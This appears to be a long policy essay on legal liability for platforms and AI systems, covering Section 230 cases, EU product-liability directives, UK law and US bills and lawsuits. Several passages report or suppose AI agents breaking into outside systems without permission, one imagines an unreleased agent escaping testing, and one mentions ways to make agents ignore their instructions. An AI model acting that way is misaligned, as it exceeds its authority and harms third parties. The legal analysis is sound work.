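Courts have done more than Congress to narrow the law. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit by the parents of young men who died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents said a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed had encouraged the driver to speed. Their claim concerned a feature Snap had built and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

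Lawyers used the same reasoning against features that they said kept children on social media, such as endless feeds and frequent notifications. By August 2026, more than 3,000 such suits were in federal court, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The states' case grew out of an investigation that followed newspaper reports, first in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, based on internal documents that an employee had leaked. After 25 years of immunity, litigation had produced so little evidence about platforms that some of the most important evidence came from a leak.

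Two juries ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered it to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its services were (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August a judge there added $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, liable for harming a young woman's mental health and awarded $6 million. Meta argued that Section 230 protected the company because she was addicted to other people's content (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The trial judge left the verdict in place, and both companies appealed in July.

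Meta's argument has some merit, since endless scrolling depends on having content to scroll through. But a company can check ages or limit late-night notifications without reviewing posts. The highest court of Massachusetts accepted a distinction of this kind in April 2026, when it held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims because the alleged harm came from Instagram's design, not from the content it published (Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026)).

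Whether a platform can appeal before trial matters just as much to the cost of a lawsuit. In *California v. Meta* (2026), reproduced by FindLaw, Meta tried to appeal before trial against a ruling that let many federal claims proceed. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal because Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. The judges observed that Congress knows how to grant such a right and had done so explicitly in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

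Mike Masnick, a long-standing defender of the law, objected in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the law's main benefit is the quick dismissal of bad cases. Cope (2026) argued in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that Meta can afford a long case but smaller services can't, so they will delete more. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The critics are right about the expense for a service that loses its first motion. But trial judges can still dismiss a suit at the outset, and they can allow an early appeal on a disputed legal question. In Meta's case, the trial judge had already dismissed some of the claims because of Section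 230.

The states' trial began in California that month and lasted about a week. On 26 August, before chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle with 47 states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that Meta would also limit children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours and introduce stronger age checks. In November Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection, which ended the second Los Angeles test trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

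The suits have therefore changed products and led to large payments, but have produced few final rulings on what a platform owes its users. Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers in general, and one young woman's case cannot settle that question. Courts might have reached this stage sooner if they had been hearing such claims since the 1990s, though they would also have heard many that deserved to fail.

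### Text that an AI model writes

Section 230 protects a company from liability only for information that someone else provided. When a chatbot composes a false accusation, its developer looks more like the author than a bookshop. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied protection to a housing site for discriminatory answers because the site had written the questions and required users to choose from its list of answers. A developer usually contributes more than that to a chatbot's answer. At the *Gonzalez* hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and would not be protected. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, have also said that it doesn't cover such text.

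The contrary argument is that a model learns from text that other people wrote, and the user chooses what to ask. If a user pastes in a libel and asks the model to correct the spelling, the user wrote most of the result. A search tool that quotes a web page word for word also resembles an ordinary search engine, which courts have protected. These examples support protecting particular outputs, but not everything a model produces.

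Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI, partly because developers have often relied on other defences. OpenAI, for example, won a defamation case in Georgia in 2025 under ordinary defamation law. Congress has not settled the question either. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote that December, but one senator's objection blocked it. A new law to shield AI developers would grant immunity separately from Section 230.

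The freight company's claim is simpler because it concerns a break-in, for which the developer could be liable without being treated as the publisher or speaker of anyone's words. Section 230 would therefore be a weak defence even if a court decided that it covers some chatbot output.

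## Europe and Britain: a withdrawn directive and a wider product law

In September 2022 the European Commission made two proposals to make it easier for victims of AI harm to claim compensation, whereas Congress had responded to an early ruling about online services by granting immunity. One proposal would have helped people prove that somebody's carelessness had led an AI system to cause harm, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The other extends strict liability for defective products to software and applies from 9 December 2026. Britain has left most AI harm to existing law, but it legislated for self-driving cars before they were on sale.

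### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *Directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2022) would have kept each country's rules on fault and helped victims with evidence. It would have applied to businesses as well as individuals, and to any kind of damage that national law already compensated.

The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) includes recruitment software among its examples. Suppose a 56-year-old woman applies for a job, and screening software ranks her so low that nobody reads her application. She suspects that the developer trained the software on records of past hires, nearly all of them under 40. Equality law already helps her against the employer, which must disprove discrimination once she shows facts that suggest it. But to recover damages from the developer for carelessness, she would have to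 prove that it was careless, that this lowered her ranking, and that she didn't get the job because of the low ranking.

The directive's disclosure rule would have helped her prove carelessness. If the developer refused to show her its training and testing records, a court could have ordered it to hand over whatever was necessary and proportionate. She could have asked for this order even before suing, if she had enough facts to make a claim plausible. If she had already sued and the developer disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the developer had breached the duty in question. The rule would have applied only to "high-risk" systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes recruitment software.

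A second rule covered whether the carelessness had caused the score. Suppose the records showed that the training data did not meet the AI Act's quality requirements. If the poor data was reasonably likely to have affected her score, the court would presume that it had. The developer could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the software still ranked her low after retraining on better data. She would still have to prove that the low score was the reason she did not get the job.

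Suppose that without the directive she has a 60% chance of proving carelessness, a 50% chance of linking it to the score, and a 90% chance of linking the score to the lost job. Her overall chance of winning is 27%. If disclosure raised the first figure to 75% and the presumption raised the second to 80%, her overall chance would rise to 54%. That would move it above the 40% threshold at which testing became worthwhile under negligence in the freight example, so the directive could have affected precautions as well as compensation.

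The directive would have done less for the freight company. An agent that collects prices is not normally a high-risk system, so the company could not have used the disclosure rule. The presumption would have applied only if the court thought it excessively difficult for the company to prove the link between the developer's carelessness and the break-in.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission had also considered strict liability with compulsory insurance. In a consultation, consumer groups, academics and members of the public strongly supported that option, but most businesses called it disproportionate. The Commission therefore proposed to begin with the rules on evidence. Member states would collect data on how these rules worked, and five years after the deadline for putting them into national law, the Commission would review whether some AI systems needed strict liability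 and insurance.

In the earlier test for waiting, this approach had a low k, because companies would have had to spend relatively little that they could not recover after a repeal. The monitoring would also have raised q, the chance of finding out whether stricter rules were necessary.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and member states. It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament that countries would have implemented the directive differently, so it would not have produced one set of rules. The announcement coincided with a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation of AI. Some critics suspected American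 pressure, which Virkkunen denied.

Kosma Złotowski, who was preparing the opinion of the Parliament's consumer committee, considered the proposed directive premature while the AI Act and the new product law were still untested. The European consumer organisation BEUC thought it too weak because victims would still have had to prove fault. Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would leave companies with legal uncertainty.

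Virkkunen was right that the directive would have left national differences in place, because it let countries keep rules more favourable to victims. But withdrawing it also left those differences in place, so her objection was a better argument for a directly applicable regulation than for no law. The withdrawal also ended the plan to collect evidence on strict liability.

### Software as a product

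The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and keeps manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires.

The directive defines software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. American courts still dispute whether software is a product. The directive also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A developer that designs a system capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, a rule that suits AI agents well. The law does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the defects.

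Information is not a product, however, so courts will have to decide whether the law covers harmful advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that only information had caused the harm, but the victim could reply that software which produces dangerous medical advice is itself unsafe.

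The Commission proposed the new product liability law two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet the law's final definition of a product covers general-purpose models without mentioning them. The AI Liability Directive was more closely tied to the AI Act's categories and duties. To help claimants against developers of high-risk systems, it would have relied on duties that the EU has since postponed until at least December 2027.

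### Updates and older products

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The new directive does not allow this defence for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, including defects caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. If an agent was safe in January and an update in March led it to delete other people's files, the developer would be liable for the damage.

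The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old law continued to cover only products placed on the market before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

A starting date based on a product's launch gives developers a reason to launch before that date. The AI Liability Directive would have avoided this by covering all damage that occurred after its start, whatever the age of the system. The product law partly solves the problem because a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The change must generally create or increase a risk, and alter the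 product in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. If an agent launched in November 2026 gained the ability to make payments in 2027, that change might qualify, but a routine correction would not.

### Evidence and presumptions

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a home computer and destroys a family's photographs, which cost €3,000 to restore, and the owner has never dealt with the developer. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and to organise it so that she can understand it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this is a significant change for countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

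The owner must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court will presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that sort of damage or obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If a defect is established and typically causes such damage, the court will also presume the link.

If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because nobody can explain how the agent works, the owner only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make the "excessively difficult" condition easier to meet. However, the directive generally forbids countries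 from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

The directive also increases what courts and legislators can learn from lawsuits. Member states must publish final judgments by appeal courts, and the Commission will put them in a public database. The Commission must also evaluate the law by December 2030. But confidential settlements will not appear in the database, and a case that starts in 2027 may not reach a final appeal by 2030.

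### Risks that science could not have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. It can also include knowledge that emerges while the developer still controls the product. If researchers publish a way in March to make an agent ignore its instructions, and the developer has not fixed the defect when the agent causes damage in June, the defence would probably fail.

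The law is less clear when developers know about a general danger but cannot predict when it will occur. Courts disagreed about this under the old directive. In 1999 a Dutch court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because no test could have detected the virus in that donation. In 2001 an English court rejected it for blood infected with hepatitis C, because suppliers knew that some bags carried the virus, even though they could not identify which ones.

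Developers of AI agents are in a similar position. They know that agents sometimes break into systems, but they cannot list every task that will lead to a break-in. The defence would rarely help them under the English reasoning, but under the Dutch reasoning it might protect them from liability for many of the failures that most worry legislators.

Member states can limit or remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland excludes it entirely, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A country can also remove it for a new category of products if it shows a public interest, notifies the Commission and waits up to six months. One country could therefore try removing it for AI agents while others watched the effect on accidents and the supply of agents.

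### What the product law leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It does not compensate for purely financial loss, or for breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. The table applies both directives to the three claims.

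| Claim | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicant whom software ranks low because of her age | Disclosure, and a presumption if the developer breached certain AI Act duties | Not covered |
| Freight company with ruined servers and lost sales | No disclosure, and a presumption only if proof is excessively difficult | Not covered |
| Owner of destroyed family photographs | Same as for the freight company | Strict liability for a defect, with disclosure and presumptions |

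Victims whom the product law excludes can still sue under national fault-based law, but without the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have given them. Legislators will not learn much about these victims by waiting to see how courts apply the product law, because their claims will not be among those cases. q is therefore lower for the freight company's problem than the planned evaluation suggests.

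### Which countries were ready

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a survey of central and south-eastern Europe, also lists Slovakia. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the law would take effect on time.

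At least five countries had therefore passed their laws. In late November, Wolf Theiss still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. A few months earlier, Reed Smith had found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

A missed deadline matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a country passes its law, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who loses out may have a claim against the state. Even in the countries that met the deadline, the first claims under the directive will come more than four years after the Commission proposed it.

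### Renewed calls in October 2026

Incidents in which AI agents reached external organisations during testing revived the debate about an AI liability law. Jahangir (2026) interviewed two people about it in October for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, pointed to gaps that several MEPs had identified. Uuk argued that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large developers run experiments that can harm them.

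Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, stressed the gaps left by the withdrawn directive and how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. The freight company might face a model developer, a business that turned the model into an agent, and the retailer that used the agent, each blaming the others. Benifei wants a new European approach.

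Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, and it has already sent requests to some companies. These powers may prevent accidents, but fines do not go to victims, so the AI Act does not resolve the complaint about compensation.

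Uuk's point about experiments also reveals a weakness in the product law. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased agent in California, and it escapes and wipes a home computer in Lyon. The developer could argue that it had never supplied the agent in Europe or used it there commercially. The computer's owner might then have to prove carelessness under French law, without the directive's presumptions. A new law could close this gap by extending the rules on evidence to harm from unreleased models, without imposing strict liability on every AI system.

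### Britain relies on existing law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on AI harm in 2026. It concluded that English law needs no new liability regime for now, as Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* explains. Judges can extend contract law and negligence to AI by analogy with earlier technologies.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes how the Taskforce expects this to work. A company that builds a specialised tool may owe a duty of care to the people its errors could hurt. A developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe one, because it may be unable to foresee how others will use the model. If a defendant failed to keep records, a judge can draw inferences in the victim's favour. The Taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless negligence law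 develops further. This is a large qualification, because the need for a new law is most disputed for such agents.

English and EU law could also give developers different incentives to update their products. The Taskforce suggests that a company that issues safety updates may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, whereas the EU directive makes manufacturers liable for failing to supply necessary updates. A&O Shearman thinks English developers will still update their software, because neglecting a known danger could make both an accident and a finding of negligence more likely.

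Strict product liability in Britain generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats pure software. Northern Ireland has to follow the new EU directive under the post-Brexit arrangements, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, so the same program could count as a product there but not in Britain.

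The Taskforce's statement does not bind judges, but it may influence them. In 2019 the High Court adopted the group's analysis of cryptocurrency as property within a month of publication. Such a statement can reduce uncertainty with little effort, and judges can depart from it if it proves wrong. But it cannot give the freight company a right to disclosure or compensation that English law does not already provide.

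### Self-driving cars: the insurer pays first

Parliament took the opposite approach to self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who need not prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The Act also covers the person in the driver's seat, unless the accident was entirely due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

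Suppose such accidents cause an average loss of £100,000, and insurers recover their payments from manufacturers in three cases out of ten. Manufacturers then bear £30,000 of the average loss, and motorists bear £70,000 through their premiums. Victims are paid promptly, but manufacturers' incentive to improve their cars still depends on whether insurers can prove their claims. An insurer that handles hundreds of similar accidents is much better placed to do so than one injured pedestrian.

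The rule took effect in April 2021 but applied only to cars the government had listed as able to drive themselves safely. The list was still empty in 2025, and no reported judgment has applied the rule. The Act gave manufacturers and insurers advance notice of who would pay but produced no evidence about whether the arrangement works.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 kept the principle that the insurer pays first and replaced the list with an authorisation system. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it, and a company must take continuing responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. As of June 2025, the government planned small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027.

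Parliament could revise the 2018 scheme easily because no cars, and so no business models, depended on the list. Legislating early did little harm here, although it might have done more if the law had set detailed technical standards. The law also dealt with a narrow problem and built on compulsory motor insurance. A similar rule for AI agents would have made the retailer's insurer pay the freight company and then pursue the developer. Parliament would first have to require businesses to insure the agents they use, and insurers would have to be able to cover a single flaw that harms thousands of people at once.

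## United States: AI liability bills and lawsuits, 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a law making AI developers liable or shielding them from tort claims, although members had proposed both. People have sued developers under state tort law, and the best-known suits come from families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

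Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users converse with fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Her claims included negligence and product liability.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, declined to accept that argument so early in the case. She let product liability claims about the app's design proceed, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not claims about ideas its characters expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product law to AI systems.

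Google had not released the app, but Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and that Google had helped build its models into the app. Conway therefore let her pursue Google as the maker of a component. *MacPherson* had left open whether the company that made the Buick's wheel could be liable. Conway's ruling would help the freight company if one business had supplied the model and another had turned it into an agent.

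In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway had decided only that Garcia's allegations could support a claim. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court decided whether such an app is a product or whether its output is speech. Other judges are free to disagree with Conway.

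The lawsuits may still have changed the app. In November 2025, before the settlement, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

### Later suits against developers

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They claimed the product was defective and OpenAI had been negligent. OpenAI replied that Adam had bypassed its safety measures and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. This defense raises questions of misuse and causation, which the *Garcia* settlement left unanswered. Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California that November, four of them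 over suicides.

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams filed the claim closest to the freight company's. Adams was an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusion that she was plotting against him. Adams was a third party who had never agreed to OpenAI's terms. But her son's decision came between the chatbot's words and her death, whereas the agent itself caused the freight company's servers to fail. The freight company would also face a weaker free speech defence, since breaking into a server is not expression.

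### Existing law and rogue agents

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents had affected other organisations' systems without permission. These disclosures shifted attention in Congress from what chatbots say to children towards the effects of agents on third parties.

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits under existing law. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety depends on creators being "liable for what they build and generate". Their liability under existing law is uncertain. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that few precedents establish who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be.

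The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. It allows victims to sue hackers but expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that the law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. The warning is persuasive as a criticism of the hacking statute but too broad as a description of tort law, because the freight company could still sue a careless developer for negligence.

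Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, took a middle position at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he praised the common law as flexible enough to deal with AI, but also encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable. These views are compatible because courts can adapt negligence law to a new machine but rarely extend strict liability to a new activity.

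### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley asks why parents who can sue the maker of a defective toy car should not be able to sue an AI company.

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. The sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and a product that was unreasonably dangerous or defective. According to PolicyRisk, a breach of a safety law would count as a defect, and a court could infer a defect from some kinds of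 incidents. These provisions would make it easier to sue over opaque models, but most victims would still have to show what was wrong with the product.

The bill sets no minimum size for the developer or the harm. Its definition of an AI system covers any software that uses statistical or other algorithmic methods to make or assist predictions or decisions. A small firm's sales forecasting tool would therefore fall under the same law as Claude or ChatGPT, so a mistake in the bill would probably do more harm.

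Under the bill, a business that uses an AI system (a "deployer") would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would dismiss the deployer from the case, provided the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. If the developer was insolvent, the deployer would have to pay in its place. In the freight example, a developer with $1 million cannot pay for $10 million of damage, so the freight company could recover the loss from the retailer. The retailer could then claim the money back from the developer, but would get little. Retailers would therefore have a reason to check that a developer was insured before using its agent.

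The bill would apply to every suit filed after it becomes law, even over earlier harm. That provision is as clear as *Landgraf* requires, although developers could still challenge it under the Constitution. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. If Congress passed the bill in 2028, the freight company could sue under it over a break-in it discovered in 2026.

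A law that reaches back can influence developers before it passes, but only if they think it is likely to pass. Suppose a developer expects to pay for 30% of the harm it causes under existing law and for 80% under the bill. If it gives the bill a 25% chance of becoming law, it expects to pay for

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 80% = 42.5%

of the harm. Testing would then save it $170,000 in the freight example, less than the $200,000 cost. If it puts the chance at 50%, the share rises to 55% and the saving to $220,000, so it tests. A bill with poor prospects does little to change developers' behaviour, however far back it reaches.

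State tort law would remain in force except where it conflicted with the Act, and states could adopt stronger protections. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included similar liability rules in the Trump America AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), her draft would cover financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury. It would also repeal Section 230 after two years but keep state common law. Combining so many disputed subjects makes a bill harder to pass, as with the general tort bills that delayed help for implant makers in the 1990s.

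### Bills aimed at agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the 2026 incidents with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction at the start of October. The bill would amend the hacking statute and create criminal and civil liability. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An agent's operator would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

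Developers of the most capable models test them for hacking ability, so the freight company could probably prove that the developer knew of this ability. The dispute would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, the same difficult question that arises in negligence law. The words "should have known" are still useful, because a developer could not escape liability by avoiding the tests. The threat of prison, which Murphy has raised for executives, could also deter managers of a company too poor to pay damages.

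Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a stricter proposal, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under this rule, known as strict liability, the developer in the freight example would also bear the $100,000 of expected harm that remains after testing.

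Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, followed by a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as a broad law that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is almost exactly the freight company's case. But the word "unintended" could cause disputes. If the retailer had told the agent to get the prices by any means, the developer might argue that the retailer intended the break-in.

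Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Evaluators need that time to hire staff and write standards, but courts can apply a liability rule without such preparation. If the liability provisions covered all harm after enactment, developers would have one less reason to release agents early.

### Model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. One, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability for disasters. It applies to developers of general-purpose models that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that a legislature could change. A disaster must do at least one of the following:

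- kill 100 people or seriously injure 500;
- significantly disrupt critical infrastructure;
- do more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Any developer that contributed to the model could have to pay the whole sum and then recover shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable disasters during the next five years. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt from the Act but not from ordinary tort law. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

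The freight company could use the ARCH Act only if its loss were part of a much larger disaster. If one flaw cost 10,000 businesses $10,000 each, the $100 million total would fall well short of the threshold. At $150,000 each, the total would reach $1.5 billion, and every victim could sue without proving carelessness. The threshold limits strict liability to disasters for which nobody yet knows the right precautions. But those disasters are also the most likely to bankrupt a developer, and the model bill does not require insurance.

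The other text, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, sets no minimum loss. It would define a frontier model as a product even when a developer supplies it as an online service. A victim would still have to prove a defect, but the bill lists factors a court must consider, including the developer's testing before release and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. The developer would remain liable after someone else modified the model, unless it proved that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration.

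The product bill would also help legislators learn, because developers would have to keep test results, activity logs and incident reports for at least six years. A court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The bill would cover all harm from 90 days after enactment, however old the model is, so it avoids the incentive that the new European product law creates to launch before the starting date.

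California has enacted a much narrower change, AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Humanoid Liability notes that the law does not create strict liability and leaves other defences available. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* mentions bills in Illinois, New York and other states that would apply product liability to AI.

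The table shows what the freight company would have to prove against the agent's developer under each of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Form | What the freight company would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | A defect or other listed ground, and that it caused the damage |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, autumn 2026 | Lack of reasonable safeguards, and that the developer knew or should have known the agent could hack |
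| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | That the agent caused the damage, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act | House draft, late 2026 | That the model took an unintended action which caused the damage |
| ARCH Act | Model state bill, July 2026 | That the damage was part of a disaster above the threshold |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model state bill, July 2026 | A defect, and that it caused the damage |

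The sponsors' summary of the AI LEAD Act and the two model bills include no sunset clause or review date. The withdrawn European directive was more cautious because it provided for five years of data collection before the Commission considered strict liability. A similar review would cost little and make mistakes easier to correct.

### Bills that would shield developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil liability for errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documentation and the instructions that govern the model's behaviour, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new way the product fails. The developer would lose protection for recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct.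 The original text would have taken effect on 1 December 2025 and covered only later conduct, but neither chamber had voted on the bill by that date.

Suppose an AI tool misses a tumour on a scan, causing the patient $1 million of harm. Under the RISE Act, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice but usually not the developer. If the doctor reasonably relied on the tool, the patient would recover nothing, even if the developer was careless. The freight company would keep its claim because it was not the client of a professional who used the agent.

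Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this approach a "carrot" because immunity could persuade companies to accept audits and be open about their practices. The RISE Act's disclosures would be useful, but developers would choose what to write in them about their products. Discovery in a lawsuit can also show what a developer's employees knew.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go much further for the largest accidents. It would protect developers of frontier models from liability for accidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the accident intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

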